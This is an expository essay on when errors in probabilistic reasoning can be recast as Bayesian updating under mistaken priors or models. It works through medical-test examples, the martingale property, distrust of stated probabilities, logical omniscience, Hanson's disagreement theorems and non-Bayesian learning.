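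For the 80%-accurate medical test, if a missed case and a needless treatment each cost one unit, the four simplest rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Error rate in people with the condition | Error rate in people without it | Priors that make the rule optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 1 | 0 | Up to 0.2 |
| Treat after a positive result | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Always treat | 0 | 1 | 0.8 and above |
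| Treat after a negative result | 0.8 | 0.8 | None |

We can see why the theorem holds by plotting each rule as a point whose coordinates are its two error rates. Choosing between rules at random gives the points in between, so the points form a convex region. An admissible rule lies on the region's lower left edge, and we can draw a straight line through it that keeps the whole region on one side. The line's slope gives the relative weights of the two states. Scaled to add up to one, these weights are a prior that makes the rule optimal. For the rule of treating after a positive result, one such line contains all the points whose error rates add up to 0.4, which weights the states equally and so gives a prior of 0.5.

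The theorem takes the test's accuracy and the losses as given and varies only the prior over hypotheses, so it can't provide a prior that justifies a doctor's decision to treat people after negative results. A joint prior over hypotheses and test results can still justify it. If she believed that the test was wrong 80% of the time, treating after a negative result would make sense.

### Suboptimal behavior as optimal inference

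The complete class theorem helps support active inference, a neuroscience theory that treats perception and action as inference under an internal model of the world. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* uses the theorem to replace cost functions with prior beliefs that produce the same behavior, but notes that more than one pair of prior and cost function may produce that behavior. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* applies the theorem to a class of neural networks.

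Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) take this approach to addiction in *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*. They define optimal inference relative to the agent's own beliefs, whereas most accounts of choice define it relative to the true structure of the environment. Someone whose behavior is pathological may then be reasoning optimally from unusual priors, and the researcher's job is to identify those priors.

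Some writers claim more than the theorem supports. For example, *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* takes it to suggest that any behavior is optimal for some prior. The doctor who treats patients after negative test results is a counterexample, unless we also change her beliefs about the test.

If we do allow such changes, the claim becomes true but nearly empty, because it would hold for any behavior. In the active inference literature, *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* calls this an "embarrassment of Bayesian riches". The paper argues that some set of priors and utilities will explain anything a patient does, yet some behavior, such as that caused by dementia or drug-induced psychosis, surely comes from broken inference.

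Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, found the same problem in laboratory studies of reasoning. These studies test the theory of updating together with the subjects' conjectures about how the experiment works. Shmaya and Yariv prove that if we put no limits on those conjectures, any behavior fits standard updating, including patterns that look like overconfidence or an excessive attachment to old beliefs.

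Their answer is to limit the conjectures. If the experimenter produces the evidence during the experiment, subjects have less room for odd theories about where it came from, and standard updating again has testable consequences. For example, an agent told that a medical test is 80% accurate may still believe something else, but a different belief is much less plausible if the agent watches the test being run on a thousand people whose condition it already knows. We could still suppose that the agent thinks someone rigged the demonstration, but we can test for that specific belief by asking about it, or by changing the demonstration and seeing whether the agent's answers change.

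### One answer is not enough to test anything

Even when the framing isn't in doubt, a single update rules out very little. As Huttegger (2024) explains in *Superconditioning*, the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell showed in 1982 that, with finitely many possibilities, almost any change from one set of probabilities to another could have come from learning some proposition, possibly one that the agent has no words for. The only exceptions are changes that give positive probability to something the agent had given probability zero.

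This is why a mistaken view of the test was enough to explain a doctor raising her probability from 0.1 to 0.8 after a positive result. To check that explanation, we need to know what she would have concluded from a negative result.

### Weighting the prior and the evidence

Many of the errors that psychologists have documented fit a simple modification of Bayes' rule:

posterior ∝ prior^α × likelihood^β

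The symbol ∝ means that we rescale the results so that they add up to one. Setting α and β to 1 gives Bayes' rule. An agent with β below 1 gives the evidence too little weight, and an agent with α below 1 gives too little weight to the base rate. For two hypotheses, we can take logarithms of the odds:

log posterior odds = α × log prior odds + β × log likelihood ratio

This is a linear regression, which the economist David Grether used in 1980 to estimate how people weigh base rates and evidence (Strzalecki, 2024, *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating*).

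If the base rate is fixed and a correct reasoner's log posterior odds are plotted against the log likelihood ratio, the points lie on a line with a slope of 1 that crosses the vertical axis at the log of the prior odds. A different prior over hypotheses moves the line up or down without changing its slope. β changes the slope, so no prior over hypotheses can reproduce its effect.

α also moves the line up or down. If the base rate is 0.1, an agent with α = 1/2 and β = 1 answers like a correct reasoner whose prior is 0.25. But the resemblance depends on the base rate. For a condition that half of all people have, the same agent makes no error, and for one that 90% have, it answers like someone with a prior of 0.75. If we want to say that this agent simply has the wrong prior, we need a new prior for every base rate.

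The formula can also be read in ways that involve neither errors nor mistaken beliefs. Strzalecki derives it from an agent that chooses its posterior by trading off closeness to the prior, fit to the evidence, and a taste for or against certainty. In his terms, an agent with α = 1/2 and β = 1 gives the evidence double weight in this trade-off and dislikes being nearly certain. He also notes that some statisticians recommend setting β below 1 to protect against a wrong model, so what an economist would call a bias may be a sensible precaution. *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* (Suleymanov, 2025) attributes departures from Bayes' rule to agents that hold several priors at once.

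### Three errors on the medical test

Three hypothetical agents all know that one person in ten has the condition, and we know how each would respond to either result. The last column gives the share of results a Bayesian would have to expect to be positive in order to give the same answers.

| Agent | After a positive result | After a negative result | Positives the matching Bayesian expects |
|---|---|---|---|
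| Correct reasoner (α = 1, β = 1) | 0.308 | 0.027 | 26% |
| Underweights the evidence (α = 1, β = 1/2) | 0.182 | 0.053 | 36.7% |
| Underweights the base rate (α = 1/2, β = 1) | 0.571 | 0.077 | 4.7% |
| Ignores the base rate (α = 0, β = 1) | 0.8 | 0.2 | No such Bayesian |

The agent that underweights the evidence multiplies its odds by 2, the square root of 4, after each positive result and halves them after each negative one. A Bayesian who thinks the test is right two times out of three makes the same updates, since (2/3)/(1/3) = 2, so the two agree after any number of results. This is about as good as a replacement gets, because it is a single, easily stated belief that anyone might hold about a medical test.

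A changed prior over hypotheses fails here even with one test, because a prior can't depend on how much evidence turns up later. After one positive result the agent's odds are 2/9, and a correct reasoner who knows the test's accuracy would need prior odds of 1/18 to get there. After five positives the agent's odds are 32/9. The correct reasoner would multiply the prior odds by 4⁵ = 1,024, so they would have to start at 1/288.

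The agent that underweights the base rate also has a Bayesian counterpart, but one with much stranger beliefs. This Bayesian accepts the base rate of 0.1 and believes that the test detects only 26.7% of cases and wrongly flags 2.2% of everyone else. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 12, which raises the odds from 1/9 to 4/3, a probability of 0.571. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 3/4, which lowers the odds to 1/12, a probability of 0.077. The Bayesian expects only 4.7% of tests to come back positive, but 26% do, so anyone who saw a few dozen results could correct the mistake.

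No belief about the test would make a Bayesian update like the agent that ignores the base rate altogether. That agent starts at 0.1 and ends up at either 0.8 or 0.2. Since its probability rises whatever the test shows, a Bayesian in its place would already be above 0.1. A prior of 0.5 would fit both final probabilities, but this agent starts at 0.1.

### The martingale property

All three verdicts follow from the same condition. A Bayesian's probability for a hypothesis H before the test must satisfy

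P(H) = P(positive) × P(H | positive) + P(negative) × P(H | negative)

because the two terms on the right are the probabilities of "H and positive" and "H and negative", which together cover every way for H to be true. The agent's present belief therefore equals the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later, weighted by how likely it thinks each of them is. This is the *martingale property*. Philosophers study it as the reflection principle. For the correct reasoner, 0.26 × 0.308 + 0.74 × 0.027 = 0.1.

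Huttegger also proves the converse. If we can find weights that average a set of posteriors to the prior, then some joint prior produces those posteriors by ordinary conditioning. To build it, we multiply each weight by its posterior and use the product as the joint probability of the hypothesis and the result. The joint probabilities for each hypothesis then add up to its prior, and conditioning on any one result gives back the original posterior. For the agent that underweights the base rate, we solve q × 0.571 + (1 − q) × 0.077 = 0.1, where q is the weight on the posterior of 0.571, and get q = 0.047.

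The philosopher Brian Skyrms imagined an automaton that conditions on propositions in its machine language. Its engineer has no access to these propositions, so he sees its probabilities shift for no reason he can express. By Huttegger's theorem, the automaton can be updating this way only if its prior is an average of its possible posteriors.

With two hypotheses, suitable weights exist whenever the prior lies strictly between the highest and lowest posteriors. Whether an error has a Bayesian counterpart can therefore depend on the base rate. An agent with α = 1/2 and β = 1 has one when the base rate is 10%. When the base rate is 1%, even a negative result raises the agent's probability, to about 2.5%, so no counterpart exists. The cutoff between these cases is a base rate of 1/17, or about 5.9%.

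This requirement is harder to meet when there are more hypotheses. Suppose that 10% of people have the condition, 80% are healthy, and 10% have a related illness that makes the test come back positive half the time. An agent with β = 1/2 now has no Bayesian counterpart. To keep the average probability of the original condition at 10%, it would have to expect positives 38.8% of the time, but to do the same for the related illness, it would have to expect them 29.0% of the time. With two hypotheses, only one equation had to hold, and adjusting the expected rate of positives was enough to solve it. Translating β = 1/2 into a belief about accuracy therefore worked partly because the example had only two hypotheses.

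All of this assumes the agent expects only results that can occur. Suppose the agent that ignores the base rate also believes in a third test result, one that never occurs, after which it would give the condition a probability of 0.02. If it expects this result five times out of six, and the two real results one time in twelve each, its expected posterior is exactly 0.1. The economist Molavi has shown that almost any pattern of posteriors fits Bayesian updating if we allow imaginary signals like this one, but the agent must then keep expecting something that never happens.

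The martingale property averages an agent's posteriors using the probabilities the agent itself assigns to the test results. If we instead use the true frequencies, with 26% of tests positive, the average posterior is 0.086 for the agent that underweights the evidence and 0.205 for the agent that underweights the base rate. Neither equals the prior of 0.1, but the discrepancy shows only that the agent's model or its updating is wrong, not which. That matters for anyone who uses the property as a test, as researchers have done with language models.

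### What the agent expects to believe

We can learn more by also asking the agent what it expects to believe. In *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, Bohren and Hauser (2024) consider an agent's *updating rule*, which gives its posterior after each possible signal, and its *belief forecast*, which gives the probabilities it assigns, before the signal, to the posteriors it might end up with. They ask when both could come from a *misspecified model*, meaning a joint prior with the wrong probabilities for the signals. In their main setting, the agent's prior over hypotheses is correct, and its model is right about which signals are possible.

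Their theorem says that such a model exists exactly when two conditions hold:

- *Plausibility*: the forecast averages to the prior. This is the martingale property with the weights that the agent itself reports.
- *No unexpected beliefs*: the agent expects to reach the posteriors that its updating rule can produce, and no others. It may be wrong about how often it will reach each of them.

There is then essentially only one such model, and we can find it by rearranging Bayes' rule:

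P(signal | H) = P(H | signal) × P(signal) / P(H)

The updating rule supplies the first term on the right, the forecast supplies the second, and we already know the prior. Nothing is left to choose. (The uniqueness is only "essential" because two signals may lead to the same posterior, in which case the forecast doesn't settle how to divide the probability between them. It makes no difference to anything the agent believes about H.)

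Without the forecast there can be many models. Suppose that a test has three possible results and the prior is still 0.1:

| Result | Agent's posterior | Forecast A | Implied frequency in people with the condition | Forecast B | Implied frequency in people with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear positive | 0.4 | 10% | 40% | 4% | 16% |
| Weak positive | 0.2 | 10% | 20% | 24% | 48% |
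| Negative | 0.05 | 80% | 40% | 72% | 36% |

Both forecasts average to 0.1. Agents with these forecasts believe the same thing after every result, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them read test reports. But they differ over whether to order the test. If they treat patients only when the probability is above 0.3, the agent with forecast A thinks the test has a 10% chance of changing its decision, and the agent with forecast B thinks the chance is 4%, so the first should be willing to pay two and a half times as much for the test.

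When a test has only two possible results, the agent's updating rule is consistent with only one forecast of how often the test comes back positive. We can use that forecast to check whether β = 1/2 really amounts to believing that the test is 66.7% accurate. A Bayesian with that belief must expect 36.7% of results to be positive. If the agent instead correctly expects 26%, its error is in how it uses the result, and no misspecified model can explain its updating. A Bayesian's expected posterior must equal the prior, which is 0.10 here, but the agent's is 0.26 × 0.182 + 0.74 × 0.053, or about 0.086.

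The other condition can fail when an agent doesn't foresee its own mistakes. Suppose the agent with β = 1/2 expects to reason correctly, and so predicts that it will end up at 0.308 or 0.027. It instead ends up at 0.182 or 0.053, neither of which it thought possible. The condition is easier to meet if the test reports a fine-grained score, because the beliefs the agent expects and the beliefs it reaches can then cover the same range. Bohren and Hauser find that when there are enough possible signals, many common updating errors, including base-rate neglect, fit a misspecified model even for agents who don't foresee their mistakes.

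Repeated tests can also reveal the difference. An agent with α = 1/2 and β = 1 ends up at 0.22 after a positive result and then a negative one, but at 0.54 if the order is reversed. A correct reasoner returns to 0.1 either way. A joint prior can reproduce the agent's behavior, but only if the agent believes that the test detects 27% of cases the first time, 84% after an earlier positive, and 14% after an earlier negative. Bohren and Hauser conclude more generally that for base-rate neglect, no single model of the signal works at every prior. By contrast, for β = 1/2 on the two-hypothesis test, believing that the test detects 66.7% of cases works at every prior.

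The distinction between updating and forecasting matters for behavior. Bohren and Hauser consider a firm choosing between two technologies, each equally likely to be good or bad. The firm can pay a small cost to get a noisy report on each, but it underestimates the noise, so it overreacts to the first report and expects too much from the second. In their calculations, it stops searching too early. Correcting only its interpretation of the first report would make it search too much, because it would still expect too much from the second.

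One practical reason economists want such translations is that they can then apply general theorems about how agents with misspecified models learn. Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag showed in 1999 that an agent that sometimes misreads evidence against its current view can become certain of something false. Bohren and Hauser rewrote a broader version of this bias as a misspecified model and used these theorems to show that the result still holds. The forecast didn't affect what a lone agent eventually believed, but it did matter when agents also learned from each other's choices. With one forecast, a group could settle on the wrong answer, and with another, its beliefs might never settle.

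### Distrust as a reason for the mistaken model

A misspecified model may fit an agent's answers without there being any reason for the agent to believe it. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, think analysts should have to supply a reason, since otherwise it is too easy to explain away violations of the standard theory. The reason they propose is distrust. Someone tells the agent how a signal comes about, and the agent thinks that this account may be false. If σ stands for the stated probabilities, ρ for the agent's alternative, and τ for the agent's trust in what it was told, then the agent applies Bayes' rule to

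τσ + (1 − τ)ρ

Suppose an agent hears that the test is 80% accurate. It thinks there is a 5/9 chance that this is true and a 4/9 chance that the result is a coin toss. It will then treat the test as 66.7% accurate, since 5/9 × 0.8 + 4/9 × 0.5 = 2/3. On this test it gives the same answers as the agent with β = 1/2.

The two agents reach different probabilities when the result is rare. Suppose a new test is positive in only 8% of people with the condition and 2% of people without it. The likelihood ratio is still 4, so the agent with β = 1/2 again doubles its odds and reaches 0.182. The distrustful agent suspects that such an unlikely result came from the coin toss. It puts the chance of a positive at 0.267 for people with the condition and 0.233 for people without it, so it multiplies its odds by only 8/7 and reaches 0.113. Noor and Yang give an everyday example of this inference. A text message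 asking for money is worrying if it seems to come from a relative, but it is probably a scam if it seems to come from an acquaintance, who would hardly ever ask.

A reasoner who trusts the stated probabilities responds only to their ratios, a property Noor and Yang call Homogeneity. They show that an agent who violates Homogeneity but satisfies the other behavioral axioms that characterize Bayesian updating must be a Bayesian who mixes the stated process with a fixed alternative. Their proof needs at least four states, and the alternative may include signals that the agent was never told about. The prominent non-Bayesian rules they survey, including the α and β rule, satisfy Homogeneity but violate a different axiom. An observer can therefore tell distrust of the stated probabilities from those errors by behavior alone.

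The argument works only because τ and ρ stay the same from one test to the next. If the agent can hold a new alternative theory for each test, it can imitate β = 1/2 on both tests above. Noor and Yang acknowledge that it isn't always reasonable to keep τ and ρ fixed. Someone who suspects a salesman of slanting the evidence will expect a different slant when he is selling something else.

Holding the alternative fixed also limits which errors distrust can explain. An agent that regards the alternative as pure noise will underreact to rare signals in every experiment, but no alternative makes an agent overreact to them in every experiment. Noor and Yang also report a study by the economist Hu in which 95% of subjects behaved as if they didn't fully trust what they had been told about the source of their information. If that is typical, much of the apparent misprocessing in laboratories may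 be ordinary caution.

Distrust can even look like neglect of the base rate. Suppose that the test is 80% accurate, but the agent gives that claim a probability of one half and otherwise thinks the test is infallible. It then treats the test as 90% accurate, so its belief moves from the base rate of 0.1 to 0.5 after a positive result or 0.012 after a negative one. Over many patients its average posterior is 0.139, which is above the base rate. Noor and Yang call this pattern average base-rate neglect, though the agent gives the base rate its full weight and only overestimates the test's accuracy.

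## The view that computation errors are not beliefs

Most of the replacements so far give the agent a mistaken belief about its evidence or where the evidence came from. For instance, a doctor who underreacts to a positive result could be a correct reasoner who distrusts the test. It is harder to find such a belief for an agent who multiplies 17 by 23 and gets 381 rather than 391 because it carried a 1 instead of a 2. The agent has no evidence to misread, and it already knows everything it needs to get the right answer.

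In 1955, Herbert Simon distinguished limits on information from limits on computation. He wanted a theory of behavior compatible with "the access to information and the computational capacities" that organisms actually have (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*). A prior describes what an agent believes before it gets information. It isn't obvious that a prior can also describe an agent that has the information but can't work out what follows from it.

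### Logical omniscience

A state in which 17 × 23 is 381 would be contradictory, so 17 × 23 = 391 is true in every state, and every prior gives it probability 1. Conditioning on evidence only removes states, so it can't change that probability. An agent with an ordinary prior therefore knows every mathematical truth and every logical consequence of what it knows. This property is called *logical omniscience*. No real agent has it. Real agents have *logical uncertainty*, meaning they are unsure of things that already follow from what they know.

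The problem also applies to Bayes' rule, because Bayes' rule is arithmetic. If a doctor accepts the table of joint probabilities for the medical test, a positive result implies a probability of 4/13, and if she says 0.8, she is wrong about a mathematical fact. We can avoid this by assuming she has a different table, for which 0.8 is the right answer, but no table makes 381 the right answer to 17 × 23. This difficulty does not arise for the 1992 theorem for games, because the payoffs there depend only on what the players do, and a player can coherently believe almost anything about what others will do.

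Even theorists who study computation have tended to assume away most of the problem. According to Hanson (1998), their few general models assume that agents know every theorem a Turing machine (an idealized computer) could generate in a finite time, however long.

### Impossible worlds

One repair is to add *impossible worlds* to the set of states. Each state is then a list of sentences marked true or false, and the list need not be consistent. Some lists mark the false sentence "17 × 23 = 381" as true, and an agent can give those lists positive probability.

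But if we allow every such list, we can represent any beliefs. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.7 to rain tomorrow and 0.9 to rain and wind tomorrow. This is a mistake, because it can't be rainy and windy without being rainy. Yet we can match these beliefs with a valid probability distribution over lists by marking each sentence true or false independently, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 for "true". This distribution gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 to worlds in which it is rainy and windy but not rainy. The same method works for any set of sentences and any probabilities, so a theory that allows all impossible worlds doesn't rule out any set of beliefs.

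We can recover some predictions by excluding the impossible worlds whose contradictions the agent would notice. Someone who knows that 7 × 3 ends in 1 will rule out 382 but perhaps not 381, so we can predict that 381 is the more likely mistake. But to decide which worlds to exclude, we need to know how the agent multiplies and which errors it tends to make. Once we know that, we can predict its mistakes directly, and the prior over impossible worlds only restates those predictions.

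An agent may also have limits that no list of states can capture. Economists usually model misspecified beliefs and unforeseen contingencies by starting with a universal state space and assuming that the agent sees only part of it or gets its probabilities wrong. Hammond (2026), drawing on Schumpeter's idea of the entrepreneur, considers decision trees that grow over time in ways nobody can model accurately in full detail. If he is right, we can't always describe an agent's limits by enlarging the state space, because nobody can write down the larger one.

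### Treating a calculation as evidence

Another repair is to treat the result of a calculation as something the agent observes. Suppose the agent thinks 17 × 23 is equally likely to be 381 or 391, and checks the remainders after division by 9, using the fact that a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder. The remainders for 17 and 23 are 8 and 5, and 8 × 5 = 40 leaves 4, so the product must also leave 4. Since 391 leaves 4 and 381 leaves 3, the check rules out 381.

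If the agent knows that it gets this check wrong one time in ten, it can treat the check like a medical test that is right 90% of the time. A remainder of 4 then multiplies the odds of 391 by nine, raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.9.

This is a sensible way to reason, but it has two problems. First, the agent must judge what the check would have shown if the product really had been 381, which is mathematically impossible. Second, updating also requires arithmetic, so an agent that can make mistakes in the check can also make them in the update. If it treats the update as another noisy observation, it has to perform a further update to interpret it. At some point it must calculate an answer and accept it without another update.

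*A Model Disagreement* stops this regress by assumption. It describes two agents who exchange estimates. Each tries to report the exact Bayesian answer but can compute it only with some random noise. The paper assumes that each agent knows the typical size of its own noise and corrects for it exactly. If the noise varies as much as the correct answers do, an agent should move only half of the way from its starting point to the answer it calculated. Anyone who saw only the evidence and the final estimate would say that the agent underreacts to evidence, though it is making the best use of an unreliable calculation.

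Agents like this might be called approximately Bayesian, but that may not make them approximately rational. *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* rejects the inference from one to the other for human minds. Cognitive scientists mostly propose that the mind runs algorithms that approximate Bayesian computations, and the paper argues that even if these models succeeded, they would fall far short of showing that the mind reasons like a good data scientist. It is more sympathetic, at least as a matter of method, to the weaker claim that the brain is rational given its resources.

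### Disagreements that information can't explain

If computation errors differ from beliefs, they should give people another way to disagree. In *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, Hanson (2003) proves a theorem about agents who want to be Bayesians with a common prior but can't compute exactly. A 1998 thesis chapter develops the argument in detail.

A wannabe's estimate of a quantity is the exact Bayesian estimate plus an error. The errors can be of almost any kind and can differ from state to state. The agents do know what they are estimating, so we can't explain a wrong answer as a right answer to a misheard question. Hanson then asks for two kinds of consistency, both easy to compute:

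- *Self-respect*: an agent estimates that its own error is about zero on average. If it thought that its estimates ran 0.1 too high, it could subtract 0.1. Hanson shows that the adjustment that minimizes the expected squared error is the one that makes the average error zero.
- *Savvy*: at least one of the agents keeps its estimates consistent with a simple inequality that relates the agents' average errors to the gap between their estimates.

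Suppose two doctors have a common prior, and it is common knowledge that the first doctor's probability for some diagnosis is at least 0.3 higher than the second's. The argument in this exact case has four steps.

1. Consider all the states in which this disagreement is common knowledge. Averaged over them, the probabilities that the two doctors *should* give are equal, by the same reasoning as in Aumann's theorem.
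2. The probabilities they actually give differ by at least 0.3 on average.
3. So the first doctor's average error exceeds the second's by at least 0.3.
4. The second doctor puts her own average error at zero, and must therefore put the first doctor's at 0.3 or more. The first doctor puts it at zero.

The doctors thus disagree by at least 0.3 about the first doctor's average error. This average is taken over all the states in question, so it doesn't depend on which of them is true. An ideal reasoner could calculate it without either doctor's private information about the patient, just as it could calculate π.

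In Hanson's example of a purely computational disagreement, two people value a gold coin with a radius of 10 and a thickness of 0.1, at $100 per unit of volume. One uses 3.14 for π and gets $3,140, while the other uses 22/7 and gets about $3,143. They know all the same facts, including which approximation the other uses, and neither wants to calculate further.

The general theorem also covers agents who are only nearly sure that they disagree, but its conclusion is then weaker. For example, take a quantity between 0 and 1 and agents who satisfy both consistency conditions exactly and think their judgments that they agree to disagree are right 95% of the time. If they disagree by 0.15 about the quantity, they must disagree by at least 0.95 × 0.15 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.0425 about average error. If they disagree by 0.1, this bound is negative, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any disagreement about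 average error.

The theorem assumes a common prior, so it can't show that computational errors are never priors. Someone who accepts impossible worlds can say that the doctors have different priors about a mathematical fact, the first doctor's average error. But for agents who meet its conditions, the theorem does show that the disagreement can't rest only on what each has learned about the world. The doctors are therefore more likely to settle their disagreement by comparing methods of calculation than by exchanging test results.

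### Changing one's mind without new evidence

An agent can correct a miscalculation by thinking again, whereas a Bayesian changes its probabilities only when it gets evidence. Suppose two doctors both said 0.8, one because she forgot the base rate and the other because her prior was 0.5. If we give them another ten minutes and no new facts, the first may change her answer, but the second should not.

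The reply is that the first doctor did get evidence when she saw the result of her second calculation. This reply is testable if we take it strictly, because the martingale property should then hold for thinking as well as for medical tests. When her answer is 0.8, the doctor must expect her answer after more thought to average 0.8. Since no answer can be above 1, she can assign at most a 29% chance to ending up at 0.31. If half of the doctors who say 0.8 move to 0.31 after ten minutes of thought, their expectations about their own thinking were wrong.

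We could attribute another mistaken prior to the doctors, about how their own calculations will turn out. We would then need to say what they expect from ten minutes of thought, from an hour, and from a conversation with a colleague. We can explain any change of mind if we choose these expectations after seeing the answers. But if we have to ask the doctors beforehand, we can detect the errors again, because a doctor who says she would probably give a lower number after thinking longer should give a lower number now.

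Extra thinking time isn't a perfect test, because some errors remain however long a person thinks. A doctor who has never heard of base rates may check her answer all day and still say 0.8. Beliefs can also persist without any error in the calculation. *Rationality of Belief* describes an economics student who is certain that he is supremely gifted. When he fails his exams, he applies Bayes' rule and concludes that his professors aren't smart enough to see the depth of his ideas. He may satisfy all of Savage's axioms, but neither more thinking nor more evidence will correct his belief, because he gave the truth zero probability.

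### Sure losses

Suppose an agent will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if some claim is true, at a price equal to the probability it gives the claim. If it gives a probability of 0.9 to the claim that 17 × 23 = 381, it will pay 90 cents for the ticket. Anyone who multiplies correctly can sell it the ticket and keep the 90 cents, without knowing any fact that the agent doesn't.

Nobody can sell an agent with a coherent prior a set of bets that loses money in every state the agent considers possible. The agent accepts a bet only if its expected profit, by the agent's own probabilities, is at least zero, so the total expected profit of all the bets it accepts is also at least zero. A set of bets that lost in every state would have a negative expected profit. A doctor with a prior of 0.5 for a condition that one patient in ten has will pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a random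 patient has the condition. At that price, the doctor loses 40 cents a ticket on average. But the seller has to know the true base rate to see the opportunity, and still loses 50 cents whenever the patient has the condition.

Some updating errors also lead to sure losses. The agent that ignores the base rate gives the condition a probability of 0.1 before the test and 0.8 or 0.2 afterwards. A trader can buy a ticket from it for 10 cents before the test and sell it back afterwards for at least 20 cents, whatever the result.

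The agent that gives the evidence half its proper weight (β = 1/2) moves from 0.1 to 0.182 or 0.053, so this simple trade doesn't work. But if the agent correctly expects 26% of tests to be positive, a trader can sell it a ticket on the condition for 10 cents, buy 0.129 of a ticket on a positive result to cover the risk, and buy the first ticket back after the test. The trader makes 1.4 cents either way, the difference between the agent's prior of 0.1 and its average posterior of 0.086. If the agent instead expects 36.7% of tests to be positive, as its matching Bayesian does, the sure profit disappears.

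So a sure loss shows that an agent's beliefs are inconsistent with each other, but not every error leads to a sure loss. An agent can process its evidence badly and still avoid sure losses, as long as its forecasts are wrong in a way that matches this bad processing.

Impossible worlds provide a formal reply here too. If the agent gives a probability of 0.9 to worlds where 17 × 23 is 381, the ticket pays out in those worlds, so the agent doesn't lose in every state. But the agent never collects, because 17 × 23 is 391. To predict that the trader will take the agent's money every time, we have to separate the worlds that could occur from those that couldn't, and the reply was meant to remove that distinction.

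Losing to someone with more computing power isn't always a sign of bad reasoning, though. Someone without time to work out whether the billionth digit of π is odd can reasonably give it a probability of one half, even though anyone who has looked up or computed the digit can win money from them with certainty. A fairer standard would require only that the agent not lose systematically to traders with no more computing time than it has. By that standard, some logical uncertainty is reasonable, but answering 381 for 17 × 23 is unreasonable if the agent has time to do the multiplication.

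### Disowning a mistake

People usually correct a miscalculation once they see it. The doctor who forgot the base rate will probably admit her mistake when we point it out, but a doctor who really had a prior of 0.5 would dispute our figures.

One can again reply that our explanation was evidence, since it told the first doctor that someone else thinks base rates matter. We can test this by letting her find the mistake herself or having someone she doesn't trust point it out. If she corrects it just as readily, she isn't doing so out of respect for our opinion. A theorist could explain this too by attributing another belief to her, but could then explain her behavior whether she kept her answer or dropped it.

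Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, makes formal his argument that a prior's origin can discredit it. In an ordinary model, every agent's prior is the same in all states, so nobody can have beliefs about how priors came about. Hanson therefore adds an earlier stage, at which each agent has a *pre-prior* over combinations of states and priors. He then requires the two to agree. For the first of two agents, with pre-prior q₁, and for any event E:

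q₁(E | the agents receive priors p₁ and p₂) = p₁(E)

Under this *pre-rationality* condition, an agent's prior is what it would have believed at the earlier stage if it had learned which priors everyone would get. The second agent's prior doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so once the first agent knows its own prior, it must treat the second agent's prior as providing no further information about the world.

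Hanson considers two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is open or closed. The first gives a probability of 0.9 that it is open, and the second gives 0.2. Each thinks at the earlier stage that they were equally likely to have received each other's priors. The condition then requires the first astronomer to think that the universe is open with probability 0.9 if he got the higher prior, and 0.2 if he got the lower one. Bayes' rule implies that he would get the higher prior with probability 9/11 in an open universe but only 1/9 in a closed one. The second astronomer must believe the same about herself. They therefore disagree about how they got their priors, and each thinks that his or her own prior is correlated with the truth.

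Ordinary inheritance doesn't link priors to the truth in this way. Someone who accepts both this and pre-rationality can't let their prior depend on whether they or their sibling inherited a gene for optimism.

A prior that we invent to explain a miscalculation has the same problem. To knowingly hold a prior of 0.5, the forgetful doctor would have to think she was more likely to get that prior if the condition really was common. But she got it by forgetting something, and she would have forgotten it no matter how common the condition was. If she knows this, she has good reason to reject the prior.

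This argument depends on pre-rationality being plausible, but pre-rationality is a very demanding condition. It applies to every prior the agent might have received, including absurd ones. Someone who thinks "if a madman had programmed me, I would believe nonsense" violates it, because the condition requires them to endorse the nonsense if they learn that it is their prior. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* also describes it as awkward that Hanson needs pre-priors just to state his constraint. It grants that two people who discover that their beliefs differ only by genetic chance might reasonably average them. But they wouldn't average their values for that reason, and the line between beliefs and values is fuzzy.

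The same post suggests that we could design an agent to repair itself when it learns that, say, a cosmic ray has altered part of its memory. The agent would then disown the mistake through ordinary updating, but only if its remaining beliefs allowed for that kind of damage.

### When non-Bayesian updating predicts better

All of this takes for granted that departing from Bayes' rule is a mistake. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, show that it can be an advantage when none of the hypotheses the agent considers is true. They study an agent that moves only part of the way to the Bayesian posterior:

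next belief = (1 − γ) × present belief + γ × Bayesian posterior

With γ below 1, the agent underreacts to each observation. In the paper's main result, γ shrinks towards zero as observations accumulate, but slowly enough that the agent never stops learning. This fits a psychological finding that people underreact more when they have more data.

Suppose a coin lands heads two times out of three, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 3/4 of the time or 1/4 of the time. A Bayesian becomes certain of the first and predicts heads with probability 3/4 from then on. The conservative agent settles on a probability of 5/6 for the first hypothesis and 1/6 for the second, and predicts heads with probability 5/6 × 3/4 + 1/6 × 1/4 = 2/3, the coin's true probability. In general, the conservative agent ends up with the best weighted average of the hypotheses, whereas a Bayesian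 ends up with the best single one. The result still holds if the agent can only estimate the Bayesian posterior, provided its estimates are right on average.

Better predictions don't always mean better beliefs about which hypothesis is true. Bervoets and colleagues also consider an agent that must identify one of two states from a repeated signal. In the true state, the signal is high two times out of three, but the agent thinks it would be high only one time in ten. A Bayesian with this model becomes certain of the wrong state, while the conservative agent ends up giving the true state a probability of 7/24. If the agent instead thinks the signal would be high nine times out of ten, the Bayesian becomes certain of the true state and the conservative agent stops at 17/24. The conservative agent does better only when the Bayesian becomes certain of the wrong state.

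Nor does every kind of underreaction help. An agent with β = 1/2 still becomes certain of the 3/4 coin, only more slowly.

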